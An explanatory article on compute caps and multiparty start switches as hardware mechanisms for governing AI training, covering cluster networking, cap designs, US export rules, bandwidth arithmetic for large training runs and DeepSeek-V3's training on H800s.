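# Compute Caps and Multiparty Start Switches: Two Hardware Proposals for Governing AI Training

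## Two proposals to put limits into AI chips

A compute cap is a limit built into an AI chip on how many other chips it can exchange data with at high speed, so that nobody can join such chips into groups large enough for the biggest AI training runs. A multiparty start switch is a lock that keeps chips from beginning a large training run until several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures, which gives those parties a veto. AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. Both proposals belong to compute governance, the attempt to steer AI through the computing power ("compute") it uses.

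The standard reference for both proposals is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024), a long paper that gives each about a page. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research non-profit in Oxford), the University of Cambridge and several other institutions. The paper describes twelve ways to use compute as a policy tool. Some would show governments who is building what, others would change who gets chips, and four would enforce rules.

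The cap and the start switch are two of those four. The third, which the authors call remote enforcement, would give a chip a signed digital certificate that a regulator renews from time to time. The chip would stop or slow down when the certificate lapsed. The fourth would have cloud companies limit how much compute a customer can use until that customer has, for example, handed in an audit of its model. The idea of limiting links between chips was already being discussed. The authors note that revised US export rules had asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers.

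Controlling who gets chips is a crude tool, because a government must guess in advance which buyers will do harm, and a ban also hits buyers whose uses are harmless. A limit built into the hardware goes wherever the chip goes and applies to whoever holds it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) applies this idea to US controls on chip sales to China. The controls aim to hamper Chinese work on frontier models, the most capable models of their day, which takes thousands of chips working on one job. Chips that could make fast connections with only a small number of others might serve the same aim while still letting buyers do smaller jobs.

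### Why chips, and what the authors doubt

The case for acting on chips rests on a comparison with the other things that AI developers need. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues point to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips differ from all this in four respects:

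- They are detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, with the power supply and cooling to match. A group of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- They are excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.
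- Few firms make them. At the time of the paper Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chip design. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could supply.

The concentration of the industry probably matters most for a proposal that changes the chip itself. If one company designs most AI chips and another manufactures them, changing a handful of designs would reach most new AI chips without affecting ordinary computing. The paper estimates that in 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

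Detectability is a weaker argument than it seems. The authors concede that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that satellite photographs do not show what a data centre's computers are doing.

Most other products are regulated when they go into use. According to the paper, AI models should be regulated earlier, at training, because a finished model is too easy to copy and hide. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, thieves can steal the file, and some harms (a design for a pathogen, say) spread well beyond the place where the model runs. Training the largest models, by contrast, takes more compute every year. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

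Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, used less than a hundredth as much training compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Neither a cap nor a start switch would have affected either project, so both proposals make sense only for risks from very large general-purpose models.

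The authors call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", describe its feasibility and robustness as unproven, and warn that any addition to a chip is likely to bring new security risks. They present these mechanisms as "directions for investigation rather than shovel-ready interventions". They are more cautious about the start switch than the compute cap, and write that the switch may be justified only in extreme scenarios. Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that chips with a networking limit did not exist but could potentially be developed, and they called the start switch the more speculative of the two proposals.

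The paper's nineteen co-authors differed widely over which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, so co-authorship does not imply endorsement. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory investigation. They also call it healthy for readers to suspect bias in a paper with several authors from OpenAI. The two proposals are best read as preliminary sketches.

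### How thousands of chips train one model

Both proposals depend on the fact that one chip cannot train a model alone. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In each step of training, the chips pass a batch of examples through the model layer by layer. The results that each layer passes to the next are called activations. The chips compare the model's predictions with the right answers, then work backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. These values, one for every weight, are called gradients, and the chips use them to adjust all the weights slightly before the next step.

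A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the training of GPT-4, and a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second for an H100, of which a training run might achieve 30%. On those numbers, training GPT-4 would take about 2,100 years on a single H100, or about a month on 25,000 of them.

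Training a large model also takes many chips because one chip can't hold it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 25 chips, and training needs more memory for gradients and other data. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German trade-press article on an industry benchmark, gives the same two reasons for spreading a run over many chips: the models don't fit in the memory of a single chip or server, and developers want to finish in days or weeks.

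Developers therefore use a cluster, a set of chips networked to work on one job. They divide the work in two ways, usually at once. If the model is too big for one chip, they split it across several. These chips must pass activations forward and gradients back during every step, and each must wait for its neighbours' results before it can continue. Developers also run several copies of the split model, each on different examples. The copies need to exchange data only at the end of a step, when they average their gradients, but they exchange a lot of it because there is one gradient for every weight.

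The links between chips differ in speed. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes the usual layers of links in Prometheus, a cluster that Meta is building in Ohio. Nvidia's NVLink joins 72 chips, in one rack or two, into a group with very high interconnect bandwidth (the amount of data per second that chips can exchange). A slower network connects many such groups within a building, and another layer connects the buildings.

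No one disputes that the network between racks is slower than the one inside the fast group, but estimates of how much slower vary. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, put Nvidia's bandwidth between racks at 200 gigabytes per second, against up to 800 for Huawei's new system, according to Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work*. These figures come from a competitor of Nvidia and deserve some caution. Because the network between racks is slower, engineers keep the constant traffic in activations inside the fast group as far as they can and send mostly gradients between racks.

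A compute cap would deliberately widen this gap. Chips inside a permitted group, or pod, would keep their full speed, but traffic leaving the pod would be very slow. In some designs the manufacturer fixes the members of a pod in advance, while in others each chip checks its partners against a number that an authority can change.

Firmware, which matters for both proposals, is the software stored on a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions, underneath anything the user installs. Many of the rules under discussion would sit partly in firmware because a manufacturer can update it after sale. However, an attacker who can replace the firmware can remove the rule. Rules fixed in the chip's circuits are harder to remove, but also harder to correct.

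A digital signature is the usual defence against such replacement, and the start switch relies on signatures too. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and a message, such as a firmware file or a request to start a job. A chip that stores the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved that exact message, but not that the message is true.

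### Networking caps, FLOP thresholds and shutdowns

A compute cap is a limit built into the chip, though the word "cap" can make it sound like a legal limit on total training compute. Laws do use such totals. The EU's AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Crossing a legal threshold like these creates a duty for the developer but has no effect on the chip.

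A networking cap instead restricts how many chips can work closely together at one moment. At the speeds given above, 1,000 H100s would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in about thirteen months, and 100,000 would reach it in about four days. The law treats the two models alike, but a cap that held pods to 1,000 chips would permit the thirteen-month run and obstruct the four-day one. A cap therefore makes large totals slow to reach but does not exactly enforce a FLOP threshold, because developers can still pass the threshold by training for longer. The most similar legal rule was another clause of the same US order, which told companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

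The start switch is easily confused with an emergency shutdown, which turns off a model already in use. Sastry and colleagues discuss shutdown separately, and it would work quite differently. If investigators can trace harmful output to a particular model, regulators could ask the company whose computers run it to turn it off, much as authorities now take down the servers of an illegal drug market. Remote enforcement, which relies on a certificate that expires, could also disable chips while they are running. The press tends to call any such mechanism a "kill switch".

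A start switch prevents a training run from beginning until the approving parties give permission. A shutdown, by contrast, leaves a model running until somebody notices a problem and acts, and by then other people may have copies. The start switch avoids that problem but does not control models that already exist. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, the press announcement of the paper, describes it as a digital veto on risky AI "before it feeds on data". The paper also mentions votes on the riskiest "inference jobs", which run finished models, so the same lock could in principle cover very large deployments, though only on chips that contain it.

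### The size of clusters in 2026

AI supercomputers have grown much larger since the 2024 paper appeared, when a large one had tens of thousands of chips and used up to dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Measured in H100-equivalents, each the peak performance of one H100 chip, the record rose from 100,000 in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus held it.

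Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest by electrical power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 followed at about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

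Colossus 2 ranks first in computing capacity, according to a November report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Hardwareluxx reports that it contains 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300. The same Epoch AI report estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is still a large site, and a limit built into Nvidia's designs would have no effect there.

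None of these figures gives the size of a single training run. Epoch AI warns that an operator can split a site among many jobs and customers. The largest system in the latest round of the MLPerf training benchmark had 10,240 chips, but MLPerf tests speed, and frontier training runs are probably much larger.

Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. This matters especially for the compute cap, which relies on large training runs being impractical over slow links.

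## How a cap on chip networking would work

The best-known version of the compute cap began as a question in an export rule. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In the second of seven questions to the public at the end of the rule, the bureau asked for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern".

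In the bureau's example, a manufacturer would sell a product containing a set of AI chips, along with the ordinary processors (CPUs) and network cards that serve them. Up to about 256 AI chips in the set could exchange data at high speed. Traffic between the set and anything outside it could not exceed 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might use a digital signature to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. It would keep its private key in a root of trust, a tamperproof part of the device on which its other security checks depend.

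The US government offered the figure of 1 gigabyte per second only as an illustration. The limit applies to the whole pod, not to each chip, which is easy to miss in later accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the proposal as a restriction on communication between chips outside a permitted pod, which a reader could take as an allowance for each chip. If 256 chips share 1 gigabyte per second, each gets about 4 megabytes per second, which is slower than many home broadband connections. If each chip has its own gigabyte per second, the pod can send 256 gigabytes per second, or 256 times as much.

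Limiting traffic in only one direction would probably be enough against the usual way of training, because pods that average their gradients must both send and receive. Legitimate users could still use the other direction at full speed, for example to load training data into a pod whose output is slow.

The bureau suggested that it could exempt chips with such a limit from the export-control entries that cover advanced AI chips and the computers built from them, which would have given manufacturers a reason to cooperate. It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, estimates of the time and cost of bringing them to market, and comments on the demand for them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, welcomed the question in the *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments*.

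The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, another proposal for US policy, would keep the existing controls and extend them to chips that lack certain security features. The features it suggests include selling chips in fixed sets and restricting their bandwidth. A manufacturer would then add a cap to avoid new controls, rather than to escape existing ones as under the bureau's idea.

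### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues turned the bureau's example into a design called the "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of the designs, and grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It describes how a fixed set and its main alternative might work, and how people might defeat them.

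In a fixed set, the list of members is settled before the chips go into use. Whoever assembles the pod authorises each chip to connect at high speed only with the others on the list, which the root of trust protects. The chips also test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the links, and stop working if they find one. The owner can still load data and take out results, but only over a very slow connection. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying a model with a trillion weights out of the pod would take a little over half an hour.

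The main attraction is that after the chips are sold, no authority needs to send them messages or keep a register of who may connect to whom. The design also resembles Nvidia's existing 72-chip groups, adding only a deliberate slowdown in communication outside the group.

A pod of 256 H100s, working alone at the speeds assumed earlier for GPT-4, would need about eight years to repeat that model's training. However, a limit on the number of chips becomes looser as chips get faster, so a regulator who wanted to hold a pod's computing power constant would have to lower the limit with each new generation.

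Chips and networking equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators must replace some of them regularly, but a replacement is not on the original list. Unless somebody can change the list, the pod shrinks with every failure. An attacker could try to exploit the procedure for changing it, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to do it.

An attacker has several other options. The most direct is to break the root of trust and add chips to the pod. A subtler one is to bypass the restricted links. Each AI chip has a separate connection, called PCIe, to its server's CPU, which is connected to the network, so an operator could send data through the CPU to chips elsewhere. This would be slower than using the direct links, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe connections to make it slower still.

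The bureau's version handles this problem better than a rule that covers only links between AI chips. It includes the CPUs and network cards in the set and limits all data that crosses the set's boundary, whatever route it takes. However, the manufacturer must secure every external connection on the product, including those on parts that another company may have made.

### Adjustable caps

With an adjustable cap, the choice of which chips may work together can be made later. The manufacturer gives each chip a cryptographic identity, and chips check one another's identities before they exchange data. Usually, one chip sends another a random number to sign and checks the returned signature. The number is new each time, so an impostor cannot pass by replaying an old signature.

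Each chip also stores a limit on how many other chips it may communicate with. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change this limit. The chip periodically checks its limit, and if the authority has lowered it, the chip restricts or shuts down communication with the chips beyond the new limit. O'Gara and colleagues mention a limit on total bandwidth as another possibility.

A cap on the number of chips is more flexible than a fixed set. The owner can replace a broken chip with any other chip that has a valid identity. A regulator could allow a hospital 64 chips and a licensed AI company 50,000, using the same hardware, and change either number later.

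O'Gara and colleagues first describe a cap on the total number of connected chips, but their more detailed account instead caps the number of partners each chip may have. Chips arranged in a ring need only two partners each, and they can average gradients by passing partial sums around a ring of any length. A cap of eight partners per chip would therefore allow a cluster of any size if its builders chose a suitable layout.

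To limit the cluster itself, the chips need information about the whole group. The authority could, for instance, sign a list of members, and each chip could block communication with any device not on its list. The adjustable cap would then be a fixed set with an editable list. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how to combine the identity checks of single devices into a system that controls the total.

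Changing the cap remotely also creates weaknesses. An attacker could try to raise chips' caps by sending them a forged instruction. Signatures should prevent this as long as the authority's private key stays secret, but an attacker could still replay a genuine instruction that has since been withdrawn, so the chip must be able to tell old instructions from new ones. The operator also controls the network that carries the instructions and could block one that lowers the cap. A sound design would probably need permissions that expire, so that a chip cut off from the authority falls back to a low cap.

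O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build a cap that is adjustable after manufacture without making it easy for a moderately resourced attacker to bypass.

### Encrypted links

Chips could also encrypt everything they send to one another. A chip without the right secret key might still receive the data, but it couldn't read it. Whoever hands out the keys would therefore decide which chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues credit Petrie and colleagues (2024) with linking encryption to limits on the number of connected chips.

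This design requires less trust in the equipment between the chips. Even if an operator rearranges the cables or replaces the switches (the devices that pass data between many machines), outsiders still cannot read the traffic. Encryption can also close the ring loophole if the authority gives all members of a permitted group the same key and no chip ever holds the keys of two groups. A chip outside the group then cannot join by connecting to just one or two members. Giving each pair of neighbours its own key would leave the loophole open.

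Some of the hardware exists. Nvidia's H100 has dedicated circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic as part of confidential computing, a set of features meant to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. To extend this protection to jobs on several chips, Nvidia would probably need similar circuits on the fast NVLink connections. Customers also have reason to want these circuits, because encryption keeps a thief from copying a model's weights as they pass between chips. Chips are therefore more likely to already have the circuits for a cap that depends on encryption than for one that depends on a feature with no commercial use.

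If manufacturers don't add the circuits, chips could instead test each other's identity at random intervals. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure. Between tests, nothing verifies that the chip exchanging data over the link is the one that passed.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024 (2024)* describes a more ambitious arrangement, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" (FlexHEG), in which governments would agree on rules for chips and change them only through a shared cryptographic procedure. The mechanism would be open source so that every party could inspect it. In Ansari's account, an extra processor in a protected enclosure sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and encrypts and authenticates the data that the chip sends. Nobody has yet worked out how much this would slow the chip down, which matters a great deal for links that carry traffic in every training step.

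Encryption is not enough on its own, because the owner has to get the finished model out in readable form, and any exit that can carry readable weights can also carry readable gradients. A design with encrypted links must therefore also limit the speed of those exits, so the links supplement a pod's slow boundary more than they replace it.

All three designs share another weakness. Pods that are supposed to be separate can each train a copy of the same model, and if the chips in each pod average their gradients first, only one set of gradients per pod has to reach the others. An attacker could therefore compromise a few devices, use them as bridges for the averaged gradients, and leave the rest of the hardware untouched. One compromised chip in a pod of 256 might be enough. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this could make cheating far easier than under a mechanism that an attacker must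 defeat on every chip.

### Switches, network cards, software and buildings

A limit could be placed in the AI chips, in the switches and network cards that connect them, in the software that manages a cluster, or in how a data centre is built and rented out. These options differ in how much of the cluster is visible and in who could tamper with the limit.

| Where the limit sits | What is visible from there | Who could alter it |
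|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Its own links and, with identity checks, the chips on the other end | The manufacturer, through firmware; an attacker who breaks the chip's security |
| CPU in the server | The chips and network cards in that server | The owner, who controls the server's software |
| Network card or switch | Devices connected directly to it | The owner, who can replace it or try to alter its firmware |
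| Cluster management software | Most of the cluster's layout | The operator, at little cost |
| Data centre or cloud company | The hardware, the network layout and the power use at its own sites | The company itself, subject to any inspection |

Management software gives the best technical view of how a cluster is connected, and Nvidia's tools already provide operators with detailed information about this. A limit in this software would be the easiest solution for an operator who wants to comply, but one who doesn't can modify the software or run something else. Data centres also use many layouts and mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could adapt all these tools to enforce one rule.

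Switches and network cards are harder to alter than software, but they monitor only part of the system, so a switch in one rack cannot directly detect how many racks there are. Limiting them would also affect people doing work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation, because they use the same equipment. Buyers could also look for unrestricted switches from other suppliers, so a rule for switches would have to cover many more products than a rule for AI chips.

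Data centres and cloud companies are better placed to know how large a cluster is. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record their customers' hardware, chip-hours and network layout for billing and fraud detection, and they routinely limit how many chips a customer can use. These limits work as long as the company cooperates and the customer can't go elsewhere. But a customer can split a job between several companies, and a developer with its own data centre isn't subject to them. Inspectors could visit such a site and count the chips and cables, but they can't be there all the time.

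The operator thus has the most control over the places where the most information about the cluster is available. A government that trusts its companies, or can punish them, may find it sufficient to enforce the cap through software and the data centre. If an operator in another country intends to cheat, only enforcement on the chip is hard to defeat, but the chip has the least information about the cluster as a whole. Much of the design work therefore goes into identities and keys, which let a chip check what it is connected to without relying on the equipment in between.

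### How close the designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rated two kinds of networking limit separately. He rated limits inside the chip "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, for concepts with no clear path to implementation. He rated limits on cluster size in infrastructure outside the chip "near-term", the second-highest grade, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

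Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The difference between the two grades fits the comparison above, since outside limits can build on records and controls that data centres already have. But in his entry on networking limits, he gives no example of an outside limit and doesn't estimate how well one would work. "Near-term" describes how soon somebody could build the limit, not whether it would hold against a determined operator.

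Ansari's "speculative" grade may be slightly too low for the chip. The next grade up, "requires R&D", covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. That seems a fair description of the fixed set, since the H100 already has fast links, a root of trust and some encryption circuits. Ansari gives off-switches built into chips that higher grade. Networking limits differ from them in that nobody has settled what the limit should be. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate large-scale computing, and he cites doubts about the long-term value of any limit as training methods come to need less communication.

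A fixed set with a slow boundary is closer to being ready than an adjustable cap, because it mostly rearranges parts that manufacturers know how to make. An adjustable cap also needs a secure way to change limits on chips that somebody else owns, and an institution to decide on the changes. If a government wanted a first version soon, the fixed set would be the more plausible choice, despite the trouble with repairs.

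### Clusters defined in law

A government can also define a large cluster in law without changing the chips. The revoked US order's definition covered clusters that exceeded its threshold of 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed to carry out the order, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

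The bandwidth figures in the order and the 2023 request for comments serve different purposes. The order uses link speed as part of the test for whether a group of machines counts as a cluster, and owners may make the links as fast as they like, whereas the request's figure is a ceiling that the hardware enforces. The units also differ. The order's 100 gigabits per second is 12.5 gigabytes per second, so the links it describes are more than twelve times as fast as the entire boundary of the bureau's example pod.

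A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) sets a limit of 16 H100s, far below the US order's threshold of about 100,000. A pod of 256 H100s would be about 1/400 of the order's threshold but 16 times the treaty's limit. A government would therefore have to choose the size of its pods with a particular legal rule in mind.

The two limits also need different kinds of enforcement. A site with 100,000 H100s is conspicuous, but sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers. They would draw about 20 kilowatts before cooling, based on the power use reported for Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s, and a load that small could be hidden in an ordinary office building. Enforcers of so low a limit would have to track the chips themselves, since they could hardly rely on spotting the buildings.

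Legal definitions are easier to correct than hardware. By May 2026 the largest site had more than seven times the computing capacity that the US order treated as reportable. A legislature can raise or lower such a threshold for every cluster at once, whereas with a fixed set, new rules apply only to new chips. An adjustable cap comes closer to the flexibility of law, but it requires a remote-control channel that attackers would try to exploit.

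The legal approach relies on what companies report, and Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the computing figures. Hardware designed for a cap could help auditors check those figures without limiting cluster size. Chips that can verify one another's identities could also sign a record of which chips they worked with, and an auditor could compare these records with the company's report. O'Gara and colleagues consider this kind of verification useful in its own right, and reserve limits on cluster size for cases where the risk is high enough to justify them. The records would make it harder for a company to report only part of a cluster, though they would not stop a forbidden training run.

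## How tight a bandwidth limit must be to stop a large run

Nobody has built chips with a compute cap, so nobody can measure how much one would slow a large training run. But simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate and shows which assumptions matter most.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers close to those Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it released in 2024. A developer trains a model with 400 billion weights on 16,384 chips, arranged in 64 pods of 256. In each step the chips process 16 million tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

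Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step therefore takes 6 × 400 billion weights × 16 million tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which the 16,384 chips complete in 5.9 seconds.

The pods must then average their gradients. Each pod has a complete copy of the model, so it has 400 billion gradients, or 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. In the usual method, each pod splits its gradients into 64 parts. The pods pass these parts around a ring, adding their own values on the way, until each pod holds the finished sum for one part. They then pass the finished parts around the ring until every pod has all of them. Each pod sends 63/64 of 800 gigabytes in each of these two stages, or about 1.6 terabytes in total.

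If the limit is 1 gigabyte per second for each chip, or 256 for the pod, the exchange takes about 6 seconds. If the limit is 1 gigabyte per second for the whole pod, it takes about 26 minutes. Over a run of a million steps, which is 16 trillion tokens, the difference is enormous:

| Speed out of each pod | Time to synchronise one step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 12,800 GB/s (ordinary cluster network) | 0.1 seconds | 69 days |
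| 256 GB/s (1 GB/s per chip) | 6 seconds | 139 days |
| 100 GB/s | 16 seconds | 250 days |
| 10 GB/s | 2.6 minutes | 5 years |
| 1 GB/s (for the whole pod) | 26 minutes | 50 years |

The top row assumes a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each chip, a common speed in clusters of H100s.

If a regulation set a limit of 1 gigabyte per second without saying what it applied to, the run could take five months or fifty years. The five-month figure is probably too high, because chips can start sending the gradients of the last layers while they are still computing those of the earlier ones, so much of the 6 seconds need not lengthen the step. With a limit on the whole pod, this overlap saves at most 6 seconds out of 26 minutes.

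The developer could also split one copy of the model across all 64 pods instead of giving each pod its own copy. The pods would then exchange activations rather than gradients. If each token's activations are 16,384 two-byte numbers, a pod in the middle of the chain sends about 0.5 terabytes forward in each step and the same amount back. Sending both at 1 gigabyte per second takes 17 minutes, which is less than the 26 minutes needed to exchange gradients but still far too slow.

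### When extra pods stop helping

A single pod could do the whole run without sending any gradients across its boundary. Each step would take 375 seconds, and the run would take about 12 years. With a limit of 1 gigabyte per second for each whole pod, 64 pods working together would take 50 years, so the developer would finish sooner using only one.

This gives a natural standard for how tight a limit must be: tight enough that joining pods together makes ordinary training no faster. Suppose a single pod needs C seconds to compute a step, the gradients take up G bytes, and each pod can send B bytes per second. Then K pods need

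C/K + (2G/B) × (K − 1)/K

seconds for a step, if computing and sending don't overlap. This equals C when B = 2G/C, whatever the number of pods. In the example, the break-even speed is 1,600 gigabytes divided by 375 seconds, or about 4.3 gigabytes per second. Below that speed, every added pod slows the run.

The break-even speed also doesn't depend on the size of the model. Doubling the number of weights doubles the number of gradients, but it also doubles the time needed to compute a step. If P is the pod's speed in FLOP per second and T is the number of tokens per step, the break-even speed is 2P/(3T) bytes per second. So a regulator needs to know how fast the pods are and how many tokens developers will process between exchanges, but not how large future models will be.

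The number of tokens is the weaker point, because the developer chooses it. With 68 million tokens per step instead of 16 million, the break-even speed falls to 1 gigabyte per second, and a limit at that level no longer makes extra pods useless. Developers can't raise the number forever, because beyond some point more tokens hardly improve a step. They can also reduce the data each pod sends. If a device outside the pods adds up the gradients, each pod sends them once rather than twice, and using one byte per gradient rather than two halves the amount again. Even with both of these reductions, a step would take 64 pods slightly longer than it takes one pod. Methods that synchronise less often are a more serious threat to the cap.

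The limit on outgoing traffic does not slow a run that fits inside one pod. If the pods in the example had 8,192 chips each, one of them could complete the run alone in about 136 days, even with no outside links. Larger pods also weaken a limit that applies to each chip, because every added chip raises the pod's total allowance. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second per chip would add about 22 seconds to each step in pods of 72 chips, but only 1.5 seconds in pods of 1,024.

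For ordinary training, a limit of 1 gigabyte per second around a pod of 256 chips looks tight enough to stop a large run, by a factor of about four. The same limit on each chip is far too loose.

### The export rule of October 2022

The closest thing to a real test is a US rule that restricted chip sales to China based partly on link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required an export licence for any chip that both carried at least 600 gigabytes per second over its links to chips other than memory, counting both directions, and had a computing score of at least 4,800. A chip could reach that score with, for example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The bureau would refuse most licences for China.

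The rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by bringing a chip below just one. The rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher link speed, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by slowing a chip with a setting that the buyer could undo. Any real compute cap would also need a limit that the buyer could not undo.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. It kept nearly all the computing power that matters for AI and slowed the NVLink connections. The usual figure for both chips is 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, on which Nvidia based the A800, and 900 for the H100, on which it based the H800.

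A chip just below the threshold could still send nearly 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 75,000 times each chip's share of the bandwidth limit around the bureau's example pod. The rule also didn't limit how many A800s or H800s a buyer could connect.

The bureau dealt with large clusters in a separate part of the rule, which restricted the supply of certain items for "supercomputers" in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) of total computing power in the 64-bit arithmetic common in science, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. The system had to fit within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of racks covering 6,400 square feet of floor. The restriction depended on where the items were going and what they were for, and nothing in the chips enforced it.

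A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the thresholds for chips. A data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if its computing score was at least 4,800, regardless of the speed of its links. A score of 1,600 was enough if the chip also had a high "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the bureau had removed the measure Nvidia had designed its chips for China around.

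In the document, the bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the measure of link speed. But the new thresholds it sets out later use only computing power and density, and those thresholds are the ones exporters had to follow.

The bureau's main reason was that chips below the old thresholds were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". It had learned that some of them could train models nearly as well as the chips it already restricted. It added the density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with multiple smaller ones. An official quoted in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily said the target was "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer combines less powerful chips to get similar performance.

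That is close to the worry behind the compute cap, but the remedy is different. The density rule restricts which chips a buyer can get, not how the buyer connects them. According to CSET, the bureau adds up the performance of all the chips on one circuit board, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by putting several weak chips on a board. The chip thresholds don't add up performance across boards or racks.

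The bureau had not given up on limiting links altogether: the same document contained its question to the public about capped pods.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known model trained on H800s is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the company's technical report, the main training run used 2,048 H800s, took less than two months and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It consists largely of "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and a small part of the model selects the experts that process each token.

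This design saves a lot of computing but causes heavy traffic, since the experts sit on different chips and the activations for each token have to travel to the right ones and back. DeepSeek's engineers report that without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time on this traffic as on computing. They describe several changes:

- They saved enough memory to avoid splitting the arithmetic of single layers across chips, a common technique that relies heavily on NVLink.
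- They allowed each token to go to experts in at most four servers. The data crossed the slower network between servers once, and NVLink then distributed it inside the server.
- They scheduled the work so that chips computed one batch of examples while exchanging data for another.
- They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip to handle communication, which left fewer for the training itself.
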